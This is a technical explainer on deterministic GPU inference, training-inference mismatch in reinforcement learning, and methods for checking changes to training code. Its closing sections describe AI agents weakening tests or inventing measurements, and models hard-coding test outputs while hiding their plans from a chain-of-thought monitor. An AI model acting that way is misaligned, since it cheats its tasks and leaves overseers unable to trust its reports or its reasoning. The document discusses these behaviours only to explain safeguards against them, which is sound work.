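**Matrix multiplication** produces a grid of numbers, each a sum of products. The kernel divides the grid into tiles, and one core computes each tile in full. For small batches, ordinary kernels split the sums between cores or switch to chip instructions that add in a different order. The invariant kernel avoids this by using one configuration for every size, and it runs about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library.

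**Attention** combines information from all the earlier tokens, so its sums get longer as the text does. The engine may process a prompt all at once or in parts, and it takes some earlier results from a cache. The sum for the 1,000th token must be added in the same order whether or not the other 999 are already in the cache. The invariant kernel therefore writes new entries into the cache before it starts adding, so that all the entries have a consistent layout. Long sums must also be split between cores to run fast enough. An ordinary kernel might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, one per core. The invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, the same text makes three full pieces and one of 232, and the boundaries don't move when the load changes.

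Even invariant kernels are not enough if the engine chooses between them by batch size. Xin and colleagues found that two settings of one attention kernel disagreed on 31 of 32 log-probabilities, while 18 configurations of another kernel all agreed bit for bit with the one that SGLang's deterministic mode uses. Engineers have to measure which kernels agree because they can't tell from the source code. Their system, Detent, avoids the problem by fixing the values that determine the engine's choice before the server starts.

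### What batch invariance costs

Thinking Machines Lab's first version of deterministic inference took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds for ordinary vLLM, a slowdown of 61.5%. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang.

This slowdown affects everyone on the server, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels and then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size. It discards any tokens that don't match and resumes from the last one that does. Requests that don't need determinism skip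 the recomputation.

Another approach keeps the fast kernels but always gives them a batch of the same shape. *CoRun* does this by padding incomplete batches. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape, and reports a much smaller slowdown than with vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

| Source | Method | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | First invariant kernels in vLLM | 61.5% |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode | 34.35% on average |
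| *BlockLock* | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | More than 100% |
| *BlockLock* | Fixed batch shape in vLLM | 5.4% to 6.9% |
| Xin and colleagues | Deterministic modes of both engines, four GPUs | 67% to 930% |
| Xin and colleagues | Detent, four GPUs | 4% to 17% |

The models, hardware and workloads differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The highest figures also overstate the slowdown, because they come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. In two cases where Xin and colleagues lowered the load to what each mode could sustain, the engines' own modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long per token as Detent. But Detent is fast only when its settings suit the traffic. On one model, settings tuned for short chats took up to 4.17 times as long on long documents as settings tuned for those documents.

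### Present support in vLLM

In November 2026, vLLM's batch-invariant mode was still in beta. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, it works on NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher, three types of AMD Instinct chip, and Intel chips that support the Triton kernel language. The developers have tested it on several dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. They warn that it may reduce performance.

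When a model runs on several chips, the mode also fixes the order in which they combine their partial results. This does not yet work if the size of a partial result is not a multiple of 16 bytes, because vLLM may then switch between two adding routines as the batch changes. This case does not arise in any of the tested models.

Low-precision formats can cause a different problem. Xin and colleagues point out that some software for 8-bit numbers computes one scaling factor for the whole batch. A large value in one request then changes how the computer rounds the numbers in the other requests. Fixing the order of addition does not prevent this. The software has to use a separate scale for each token or set the scale in advance.

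### Results that differ with the number of chips

A model can give different answers on two chips than on four, even with batch invariance. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to tensor parallelism, which splits a layer's matrices between chips. The number of chips makes no difference in layers where each chip computes different entries of the result. It can matter in layers where each chip computes part of every entry, because the chips must then add their parts together.

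Take a sum of eight terms. One chip normally adds them from left to right. Two chips add four terms each and then combine the two subtotals, which groups the terms differently:

One chip: ((((((a + b) + c) + d) + e) + f) + g) + h

Two chips: (((a + b) + c) + d) + (((e + f) + g) + h)

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to add in pairs, then pairs of pairs, whatever the number of chips:

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

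The grouping is the same whether one chip does all the work, two chips do half each, or four chips start with one pair each.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of batch size and number of chips on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition mathematics problems. With ordinary kernels, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different outputs per problem, one for every combination. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to 7.87, and adding the paired sums reduced it to one. The full method increased response time by 22% to 63%. Changing only the number of chips had moved the model's accuracy by more than four percentage points, though on 30 problems that is little more than one answer.

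### Deterministic settings for training

Training is harder to repeat than inference because the backward pass, which computes the gradient, often uses atomic additions. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* warns that these can make gradients differ slightly between runs, even with a fixed random seed. DeepSeek removed several such causes from its own code. In one case, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), many cores were adding to the same attention gradients at once, so the engineers gave each core its own storage and then summed the results in a fixed order.

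Most developers rely on settings in their framework instead. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), which the project has since updated, recommends several steps:

- Set the seeds of all random-number generators, including those in the processes that load the data.
- Turn on deterministic algorithms, which makes PyTorch raise an error if an operation is known to be nondeterministic and has no deterministic version.
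- Turn off the feature that times several algorithms and picks the fastest, since it may pick a different one next time.

AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes the easy step of fixing seeds from the stricter goal of bitwise determinism. For training on many chips, developers must also fix how the chips combine their results. LMSYS did this for reinforcement learning and replaced version 3 of a popular attention kernel with version 2, whose backward pass can be deterministic. Two runs on Qwen3-8B then produced identical training curves. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives nearly the same recipe. If a run restarts from a checkpoint, developers must restore more than the weights. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also restore the random-number state, the optimiser's state, the position in the data and the scheduler's counters.

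Even with these settings, PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases, commits or platforms. Zhou and colleagues warn that a single library upgrade can break bitwise equality, which is a problem when the upgrade is the change being tested. A fixed seed also shows only one of the results that training could produce with different seeds.

*Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (Hu, Huang and colleagues) describes settings for making reinforcement learning runs repeatable in verl, an open-source training framework. The settings typically lower throughput by 10% to 30%, and by more if a second model supplies the rewards, because that model must then handle one request at a time. They do not work when a model takes several turns and uses external tools, because the tools take a different time on each run and requests therefore reach the engine in a different order. verl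 also uses a version of PyTorch's deterministic mode that only warns about operations with no deterministic alternative, so a run can finish normally without being repeatable.

### When training code and inference code disagree

In reinforcement learning, inference code usually generates the responses because it is fast, and training code then recomputes their probabilities to compute the gradient. Both load the same weights, but their kernels, order of addition and precision differ, so they assign different probabilities to the same token, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

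REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms, changes the weights in the direction of the average of

R(y) ∇ log π_train(y),

where y is a response, R(y) is its reward and π_train(y) is its probability according to the training code. This average is the right direction only if the responses come from π_train. In practice they come from π_infer, the inference code's distribution, so the model learns from responses that a slightly different model wrote. The standard correction is to multiply each term by π_train(y)/π_infer(y). If the inference code generates a response twice as often as the training code's probabilities imply, that response gets half the weight.

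The average mismatch per token between training and inference code is small, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found some tokens whose log-probabilities differed by about 1.0. One piece of code made those tokens about 2.7 times as likely as the other did. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, the researchers built VeXact, an inference engine that matches the training code bit for bit, and ran the same training with VeXact and with vLLM.

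| Experiment | Ordinary inference code | Bitwise match |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact, Qwen3-30B-A3B: training reward | Fell from 0.574 to 0.255 | Reached 0.753 |
| VeXact, same run: reward on AIME 2024 | Fell from 0.293 to 0.067 | Reached 0.534 |
| Xin and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model: training reward | Fell from 0.733 to 0.436 | Reached 0.843 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B: share of GSM8K problems solved | Reached 0.60 | Reached 0.73 |

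These results show that rounding differences alone can ruin a training run. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Xin and colleagues chose a recipe that was already known to collapse, and all the experiments in the table used mathematics problems.

The damage can also be hard to see. In one VeXact experiment, the reward in the comparison run, which used vLLM, fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while the usual estimates of how far each update had moved the model stayed close to those of the healthy run. The researchers traced the problem to a small but systematic bias in the updates. In another test, they checked whether updates raised the probability of better responses and lowered that of worse ones. The probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

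An exact match is one of several remedies. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the reward collapsed without a correction, but training went smoothly with either the standard correction or a bitwise match. The VeXact researchers came close to the matched run by limiting the correction for each token and rejecting responses with a large total mismatch, but they needed the matched run to tell which settings worked. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that correcting one token at a time also ignores the mismatch in the preceding text. *FP8-RL* (2026) cites earlier work in which replacing bf16 with FP16, a 16-bit format with more significant digits, substantially reduced the mismatch.

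*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this numerical mismatch from the mismatch caused by running inference on older weights. The numerical mismatch stays roughly constant during training, while the mismatch from older weights grows with the size of the update. A developer who replaces an inference kernel can therefore measure the numerical mismatch on fixed weights before using the kernel in training.

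### Attributing a difference and judging it

If the old and new code are both deterministic, and the weights, inputs and hardware stay the same, any difference in their outputs must come from the change. Zhou and colleagues' system, OpGuard, uses this to find faults in training at ByteDance. It compares two runs operation by operation and reports the first place where the bits differ. In one case, engineers had been unable to explain an alert from a run on more than a thousand GPUs after five days of work. The cause was a faulty kernel that had corrupted a few weights on one chip. When the faulty run first diverged from a correct one, their losses differed by only 0.00001, too little to notice on a chart.

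But knowing where a difference came from doesn't show whether it is harmful. Two deterministic versions can give different answers that are equally good. Xin and colleagues ran Detent in two repeatable configurations that added numbers in different orders and could produce different text. Neither differed significantly in accuracy from SGLang's deterministic mode. A deterministic fault, however, produces the same wrong result every time. One of the bugs that Wen and colleagues found, in which training code left out the token marking the end of a reply, could have passed any number of repeat runs.

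A bitwise comparison reports a mismatch whether the code reordered some additions or dropped a token, so the developer still needs a noise floor to help tell harmless differences from bugs. If the code is deterministic, the developer can measure one by deliberately varying something harmless, as climate modellers do. Xin and colleagues' load test provides a noise floor for ordinary SGLang. Load alone changed 33 of one model's 1,319 final answers, so a new kernel that changed 30 would not stand out, while one that changed 150 would need an explanation. Even 30 changes could still matter if they all made the answers worse.

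### Deterministic tests or deterministic production

The usual advice is to use deterministic code only for testing. LMSYS recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and Hu and colleagues advise leaving verl's off in production training. This spares ordinary users the slowdown, but deterministic modes replace some kernels and turn off some optimisations, so the tests do not run all the code that users will depend on. Every deterministic test could pass despite a bug in a fast attention kernel, because none of them used that kernel.

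Developers can reduce this gap without making production deterministic. Ordinary inference kernels usually produce the same output when the whole batch is the same, so a developer can record some production batches and replay them through the old and new versions of the fast code. This tests the real kernels, but only on the recorded batches.

Running deterministic code in production removes the gap. It also lets a developer reproduce a harmful answer that a user reports, if the developer has kept the full input, the seed and the exact software version. *DeepSeek-V4* describes batch-invariant, deterministic kernels that give bitwise agreement between training and inference. It calls the overhead minimal but gives no figure for the whole system. Deterministic code can still give different outputs on different hardware, so a company that serves the same model on several types of chip, as Anthropic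 does, would need separate reference outputs for each.

The case for production use is strongest in reinforcement learning, where a mismatch can damage the weights. With Detent, exact agreement added 18% to the time per token in the run that would otherwise have collapsed, and no more than 4% in another experiment. For serving users, deterministic tests and replayed production batches are probably enough for most code changes, unless the developer often needs to reproduce individual answers.

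## Checking a change to training code

Training a large model takes too long for a developer to repeat the whole run after every code change. Fortunately, many stages of a run have exactly one correct output, so a developer can check them with little or no training. Later checks cost more and are less exact, which suggests this order:

1. Compare the data, loss masks, loaded weights, saved state and exported model with exact references.
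2. Compare one training step with a trusted reference, allowing for rounding.
3. Run the full recipe briefly, to catch faults that need many steps or many chips.
4. If the change alters the numbers, repeat small runs with the old and new code and compare the resulting models.

Plumbline, Amazon's checking system, is the main example of the first three stages. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used it on five newly released models in three training frameworks. They wanted to know whether the training code was correct, not whether a particular change had preserved its behaviour. But a developer can run the same checks before and after a change and investigate any that newly fail.

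Small changes need these checks too, because a few lines can make the difference between correct and faulty code. Of the 308 framework bugs that Yu and colleagues studied, 48% took no more than ten lines to fix.

### Why a falling loss proves little

The loss falls even when the model is learning from the wrong tokens. Yu and colleagues describe a bug in the Colossal-AI framework that made the data loader supply the same prompts repeatedly. This repetition can make the loss fall faster, because the model memorises the examples.

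The loss can also fall when the model starts with the wrong weights. The gpt-oss-20b model is a mixture of experts, so some of its layers contain many small networks (the experts) and use only a few of them for each token. In one framework, the loading code swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in all 32 experts, and training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. A model that gave the same probability to each of 200,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 200,000, or about 12.2, so the damaged model did worse than guessing uniformly. Its loss still fell, and the run passed Plumbline's checks for stable training, which don't cover the value of the loss. Anyone who knew the expected starting loss would have noticed this fault, but a milder one might have raised it only to 1.50, which would be easy to miss.

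Comparing the loss with that of a correct run is more informative but slow. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reproduced a bug that made a model look up the wrong embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, when several chips shared the work. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct run's by 3%. The error was large in the first few layers, but the later layers worked correctly and removed much of it. Developers also have no principled threshold for how large a difference indicates a bug, and typically treat a few percentage points as suspicious.

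### Exact checks on everything around the training step

The exact checks begin with the software environment. Plumbline confirms that the job runs the intended version of the framework, with the library versions the framework declares, because an outdated library can change results without an error. Wen and colleagues cite a study of a Microsoft platform in which 35% of 400 sampled failures came from differences between the developer's environment and the platform's. Plumbline also tests the operations that combine numbers from different chips, using inputs with a known answer. For example, if eight chips contribute the numbers 1 to 8, every chip should receive the total, 36.

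**Data and loss masks.** The data check runs every conversation in the test datasets through the framework's data code. The resulting tokens and loss mask must exactly match a reference made with the model's official chat template and tokenizer. The check needs only a CPU, and it found most of the 12 data and loss-mask problems before any training began. In reinforcement learning, the data that reach the reward calculation need separate checks.

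Before loading a checkpoint, Plumbline fills every weight with the special value NaN ("not a number"). If the loading code skips a weight, the NaN remains and is easy to find. Plumbline then compares the loaded weights with the original checkpoint.

**Saving and resuming.** Long runs stop and restart many times, so the saved state must include more than the weights. Plumbline compares each chip's state after a restart, bit for bit, with its state when it was saved. The comparison found five silent problems, most of them in counters such as the position in the data or the number of optimiser steps.

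A missing counter can matter more than it sounds. The widely used Adam optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients and scales them according to the number of steps so far. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, an optimiser that kept its averages but restarted its count at 1 would make its first update too large by a factor of about

(1 / (1 − 0.9)) / √(1 / (1 − 0.95)) = 10 / 4.47 ≈ 2.2.

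In one framework, the optimiser for GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count in this way. The loss after a restart differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. NVIDIA's Megatron-Bridge requires a resumed run to be within 1% of an uninterrupted one. A 3.7% difference would fail that check, but a 0.5% difference would pass, even though it is 25 times the largest difference between uninterrupted runs. A bitwise comparison of the saved state needs no tolerance.

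After training, software exports the weights by converting them to the format that inference code uses. To check the export, Plumbline trains for one step with a learning rate of 0. This runs the training code without changing the weights, so a correctly exported model must match the original bit for bit. Plumbline then serves both models with the same inference engine and compares their behaviour. In two frameworks, the export left out a table of weights from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

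**The optimiser update.** Plumbline recomputes the loss and the weight update at higher precision from the framework's logits and gradients. Rounding makes a small tolerance necessary, so every run of the check also introduces a deliberate fault into a copy of the input. The check passes only if it catches that fault.

Storing weights in bf16 and updating them directly saves memory, but it can cause updates to be lost with almost no sign in the loss. In one setup that did this with a learning rate of 0.000005, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old values. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. An update of 0.000005 is much less than half that distance, so the new weight is rounded back to the old one, and this can happen at every step. The usual remedy is to keep a more precise copy of the weights for the updates. Developers often use small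 learning rates when they fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests, so this fault could undo much of that training.

### One training step against a trusted reference

The arithmetic of a training step rarely has one exact answer, because different kernels round differently. Plumbline therefore compares the gradient g from the framework with a reference gradient g_ref and computes the relative error

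s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The reference is normally the model's Hugging Face implementation, running on a CPU in 32-bit precision and processing one document at a time. It therefore shares no kernels or division between chips with the framework.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a component has only two weights and the reference gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The new code gives (3.03, 4.04). The difference is (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05, so s = 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. If F1 is 0.002 and F2 is 0.004, the limit is 4 × 0.004 = 0.016 and the code passes. If the new code gave (3, 4.1), s would be 0.1 / 5 = 0.02 and the code would fail.

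A single value of s for the whole model could hide a fault that affects few weights. If a bug sets a fraction f of equally large gradient entries to zero, then s = √f. With the limit of 0.016 from the example, a change could zero about one entry in 3,900 and still pass. Wen and colleagues reduce this problem by computing s separately for each type of component, such as attention or the experts. They also apply the same kind of limit to the loss on the worst document, since an average over many documents could hide one bad result.

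To save compute, the check uses only the first few layers of the model, enough to include every type of layer with its real weights. It then repeats the step with one setting changed at a time, and with texts of different lengths, because either change can cause different kernels to run. This is useful for checking code changes, since a new kernel may be correct under the default settings but wrong when the work is split across eight chips.

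The limit leaves little room for error. Wen and colleagues found errors of up to 3.44 times the floor in sound runs, and errors starting at 4.35 times the floor in failed steps with a known defect. Even this gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second group includes only steps that failed. A defect that produced an error of three times the floor would have passed and been left out of that group. The limit seems to reject sound code rarely, but these figures don't measure how many faults it misses.

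A developer could measure this by introducing faults of increasing size and recording which ones the check catches. Until then, it would be sensible to repeat any test that scores between about three and five times the floor, using different training examples. Rounding errors should vary between sets of examples, while many bugs will keep affecting the same component.

### A short run of the full recipe

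Some faults appear only with the whole model, many steps or many chips. Plumbline first runs the published recipe unchanged on a small dataset, so that its operators can recognise problems in the recipe itself. It then trains for 100 steps on each of three kinds of data: general chat, long reasoning and questions about long documents. A run passes if its records show that it followed the recipe and trained stably.

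These runs found all nine problems that depended on text length. In one, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's memory use grew with the square of the length, and training ran out of memory at the second step on a dataset whose longest text had 67,877 tokens. Another run never finished its first step because one GPU was waiting for data from the others, but every GPU looked busy and there was no error message.

Full runs were much worse at finding silent faults.

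| Part of the scan | Problems it found first | Silent problems among them |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checks, including the optimiser update | 26 | 23 |
| One training step | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code while preparing the scan | 4 | 2 |
| Full runs | 21 | 1 |
| Total | 61 | 32 |

The part-by-part checks therefore found 29 of the 32 silent problems first. The order of the scan exaggerates their advantage, since earlier checks have the first chance to find a problem. But full runs alone would have missed at least 16 silent problems, which were in runs that passed the checks for stable training. The table can't show how many problems the entire scan missed.

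A developer can check a code change by comparing a short run of the new code with an accepted run of the old code, which Plumbline does not yet do. If both runs start from the same checkpoint and use the same data in the same order, the developer can compare their losses step by step. The size of the gradient is also worth comparing because it reacts more strongly to numerical errors than the loss does.

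Engineers can sometimes diagnose a failure in a full training run without repeating the run. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out of memory on eight computers, Wen and colleagues reproduced the error on one computer in about three minutes by running a few of the model's layers on texts as long as those in the full run. The cause was an attention operation that needed far too much memory during the backward pass.

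### References that share the code's faults

Comparing code against a reference can't expose a fault that both share. Wen and colleagues point out that when a framework adds support for a new model, all its settings use the same new code. Comparing a run on one chip with a run on eight may reveal a mistake in how the code divides work among chips, but not an attention formula that is wrong in both runs.

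An older release can also be a faulty reference. One of the faults that Zhou and colleagues traced at ByteDance had been in a PyTorch kernel for seven years.

For a code change, the best approach is to compare the new code with both the old code and an independent implementation:

| New code agrees with the old code | New code agrees with the independent reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
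| Yes | Yes | The change preserved correct behaviour |
| Yes | No | The old code already had a fault, or the reference is wrong |
| No | Yes | The change corrected a fault |
| No | No | The change introduced a fault, or the reference is wrong |

A bug fix still changes the training, so the developer should not treat it as preserving behaviour. The developer may need to repeat the safety tests, because the earlier results came from a model trained with the faulty code.

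An independent reference is not always available. Plumbline takes its reference for a model's layers from the model's official release, and some frameworks run that same code. For those frameworks, the check cannot detect a bug in the release. A model may also have no second implementation, as was the case with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Wen and colleagues considered using its inference code as the reference, but that code covers only the forward pass, so it cannot be used to check gradients.

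### Comparing intermediate results: tolerances or exact bits

TTrace, later renamed nnTrace, also compares training code with a simpler reference, but it checks the output of every component instead of only the gradients and loss. Jiang and colleagues run a small version of the model on one chip and again on several. They reassemble each result from its pieces on the different chips and compare it with the single-chip result.

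To decide how much difference to allow, they run the reference twice. In the second run they change the input X by a tiny random amount ΔX, about as large as the rounding error of the number format. The threshold for the output F of each component comes from

‖F(X + ΔX) − F(X)‖ / ‖F(X)‖.

This method measures how much the model itself amplifies a disturbance the size of a rounding error. Like the climate ensemble test, it starts with tiny changes to the input. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected rounding error in the forward pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In their examples, bugs caused errors of around 100 times the rounding unit, far above the threshold.

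If the first component is wrong, the results of all later components may also be wrong, so TTrace isolates the one at fault by giving every component the same fresh input in both versions. It detected all 11 known bugs in the researchers' collection and three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. It took 54 seconds to find the embedding bug, which had appeared in the loss only after more than six hours of training.

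TTrace requires a reference that fits on one chip, and its threshold assumes newly initialised weights. It can also miss small or intermittent faults. Zhou and colleagues tried it on 20 production failures at ByteDance, and it flagged 11. Only four of the 20 had a natural single-chip reference, so they supplied substitutes for the rest. They had also collected these failures while using their own system, OpGuard, which makes the test less favourable to TTrace than one on a random sample of bugs would be.

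OpGuard uses short fingerprints of the data entering and leaving each operation to find the first operation whose bits differ, so it doesn't need a tolerance. Zhou and colleagues argue that no single tolerance works throughout a model, because a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a logit but serious in a normalisation constant. When they removed OpGuard's controls on nondeterminism and allowed differences of up to 0.001, it found the exact operation in only seven of the 20 cases.

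In 11 cases with reliable records, engineers took between four hours and 14 days to find the cause by hand. They estimated that OpGuard reduced this to between five and 30 minutes. Those estimates exclude the time needed to repeat the runs. Recording the fingerprints also slows training by 25% to 95%, depending on how many operations it covers.

Teams at ByteDance also use OpGuard to confirm that a change in scheduling, or in how chips divide the data, has preserved the computation. To do this, they must fix the order of every sum that combines results from different chips. Exact comparison therefore suits changes that should preserve every bit, while a method such as TTrace or Plumbline's step check suits changes that should alter only the rounding.

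A bitwise difference may also come from faulty hardware rather than the change. OpGuard found 21 machines whose hardware was silently corrupting data, although all had passed the manufacturer's checks. Repeating the comparison on another machine helps rule this out.

### Learned rules and mathematical proofs

TrainCheck can check a training run without a matching reference run. According to *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a separate tool for testing PyTorch models, TrainCheck records what correct training programs do, infers rules from those records, and checks whether a new run follows them. One such rule might be that all copies of a weight remain equal after each update. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step.

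This makes it useful for watching a run in progress, but it can check only the rules it finds in the example programs. A program with the wrong loss mask might follow every general rule about gradients and updates but still train on the wrong tokens. Zhou and colleagues also note that the method detects errors but doesn't diagnose their cause.

Proofs cover every possible input instead of a sample. Suppose that a layer multiplies an input x by a matrix W, and two chips each take half of the work. If x₁ and x₂ are the two halves of the input and W₁ and W₂ are the corresponding halves of the matrix, then

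xW = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂.

A program can prove from the rules of algebra that this split is correct. If the code doesn't add the two parts, or adds one of them twice, the proof fails. A numerical test might not detect that a part was left out if the test input happened to make that part zero.

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to entire training plans. The system proves that a plan for dividing a model between chips is mathematically equivalent to the model's original definition. To keep the problem manageable, it works through the plan in stages and shrinks the matrices in a way that keeps the proof valid. The researchers verified plans for Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), both far too large for a reference run on a single chip.

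In *It Takes Two to Entangle*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove a related property they call refinement, meaning that the outputs of the undivided model can be reconstructed from those of the divided one. Their system, Entangle, repeatedly rewrites one set of formulas into equivalent forms until it matches the other. A failed proof helps locate the bug. They tested Entangle on GPT and Llama 3 models.

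*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses the wider problem of proving that implementations of a model in two different frameworks are equivalent. It stresses that tests provide only empirical evidence. But a proof covers only what its formulas describe. TrainVerify could approve a correct plan even if the kernel that carries it out has a bug, and a proof about exact arithmetic does not cover rounding. Neither TrainVerify nor Entangle would detect a wrong loss mask in the data code. They are most useful when a developer changes how chips share the work, but the developer still has to run the changed code.

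### An AI agent that must first match a trusted framework

AI agents now write much of the code that developers need to check. In *ForgeTrain*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build a complete training framework from an empty repository, with no human involvement once it had started. The agent had to reproduce an established framework, such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, bit for bit before it could change the order of calculations to make the code faster.

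The exact stage compares intermediate results, gradients and the optimiser's state, and permits no difference. It includes situations that ordinary tests often leave out, such as the first step after a restart and recovery after a gradient becomes too large for its number format. At this point, the new code ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed. In the faster stage, the loss must stay within the variation between ordinary runs, and the researchers also compare benchmark scores. The finished frameworks made 4.7% to 33.2% better use of the chips than the originals.

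An agent under pressure to pass a test may try to weaken it, so the researchers kept the tests and reference results where the agent could not edit them. A second agent looked for invented measurements and altered workloads. However, an agent also wrote the tests before the work began, and if it left out an important result, the protected tests would still not check for it. Plumbline gives people more control. An agent chooses and runs the checks, but a person approves its plan and confirms each problem, and the agent cannot change the rules for passing.

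The faster stage also shows that models with nearly identical losses can perform differently on benchmarks. He and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter model from the same checkpoint in the old and new frameworks. After 48,000 steps, the losses were 1.3227 and 1.3226. The model trained in the new framework scored 4.7 percentage points lower on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and 4.3 points lower on the GSM8K mathematics problems, but 3.5 points higher on a programming benchmark.

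The researchers conclude that the frameworks are interchangeable, since the average score across benchmarks moved by less than one point in each of three experiments, sometimes up and sometimes down. This is reasonable evidence that overall ability was preserved, but weak evidence about any particular skill, because losses on one benchmark can cancel gains on another, and none of the benchmarks tested refusals. Each experiment also ran each framework only once, so there is no way to tell whether the 4.7-point drop came from the new code or from ordinary variation in training.

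### Repeated runs and random seeds

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights of a new model and to shuffle the data. A random seed determines these numbers, so models trained with different seeds start from different weights or see the data in a different order. They can end up with similar losses and still answer some questions differently.

Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which identical training runs differed by up to 2.9 percentage points in accuracy even with fixed seeds. Different seeds add further sources of variation. The study predates current language models and measured accuracy, so a developer should not use 2.9 points as an estimate of the normal variation in refusal rates. To measure that variation, the developer needs to train several models with the old code and compare their refusal rates.

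Suppose, as an invented example, that refusal rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A developer trains five models with the old code and five with the new code. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(1²/5 + 1²/5) ≈ 0.63 points.

With so few runs, the difference between the average rates would have to be about 1.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 20 runs of each version, about 0.6 points would be enough. Asking each model more questions would not solve the problem, because it would measure the same models more precisely without showing how other training runs would have turned out.

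Giving the old and new code the same seeds and data order makes the comparison fairer, but tiny rounding differences can still make the runs diverge. Starting all the runs from one checkpoint, as He and colleagues did, saves a lot of computing time. However, it leaves out variation from earlier in training, so it may underestimate the noise floor for a change that will affect a whole run.

### What small runs can say about a large one

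Small runs are good at exposing bugs in code that small and large runs share. Jiang and colleagues found 14 bugs with models small enough to fit on one chip. But a pass on a small model is much weaker evidence than a failure, since the large run may use different code. In ForgeTrain, the eight-billion-parameter model needed code to split individual layers between chips. The 0.5-billion-parameter model did not need that code, so running the smaller model would not have tested it.

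Faults can also depend on the machines. Zhou and colleagues describe a failure on 1,024 machines that did not occur when engineers repeated the run on 512, because the smaller group did not include the machine with faulty hardware. They recommend using small replays to find the cause of a problem that still appears in the replay, and warn against treating a clean replay as proof that there is no bug.

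A developer can make a small run more informative by reducing the number of layers and steps while leaving the kernels, number formats, text lengths and division of work between chips unchanged. The developer must measure the noise floor on a model of the same size, because rounding errors grow with the number of layers.

Safety behaviour is harder to test using small models. A small model may refuse requests for different reasons from a large one, or may be unable to carry out the dangerous tasks that matter most. If 20 small models show no change in refusals, this suggests that the new code has no large, general effect on how models learn to refuse. The large model could still respond differently to the change, so the developer has to test the large model's refusals after training it.

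## Checking which data reach the reward

A training step can match its reference in every digit and still reinforce the wrong behaviour. In reinforcement learning the gradient depends on the reward, and comparing gradients does not check whether the reward is right. If the code that calculates the reward receives text it should not see, all the later arithmetic can still be correct. The loss looks normal, and the run follows the general rules about gradients and weights that a tool such as TrainCheck infers. Comparing the old code with the new does not reveal the error either if both pass the same text to the reward calculation.

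The most important text to check is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep it out of the reward calculation, but in 2026 both reported that they had failed to do so for several released models.

### Why developers keep reasoning out of the reward

A monitor, usually another language model, can read a model's reasoning for signs that the model intends to cheat or cause harm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe this as a safeguard that misses some misbehaviour but is worth preserving. They warn that it may be fragile and ask leading developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

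To see how a reward can damage it, write a response as (c, a), where c is the reasoning and a is the answer, including any actions the model takes. A grader is a program or model that scores responses. If it sees only the answer, the REINFORCE update follows the average of

R(a) ∇ log π(c, a).

When the reward depends only on the answer, training still changes the reasoning, because it favours reasoning that tends to lead to good answers. But two chains of thought that lead to the same answer get the same reward, so a model can't increase its reward by hiding its plans. If the reward also depends on the chain of thought, as in R(c, a), hiding them can increase it a lot.

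Suppose a model attempts a programming task twice and cheats both times by hard-coding the output needed to pass the test.

| Reasoning | Answer | Reward if the grader sees only the answer | Reward if it also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the plan to cheat | Cheats | 0.8 | 0.2 |
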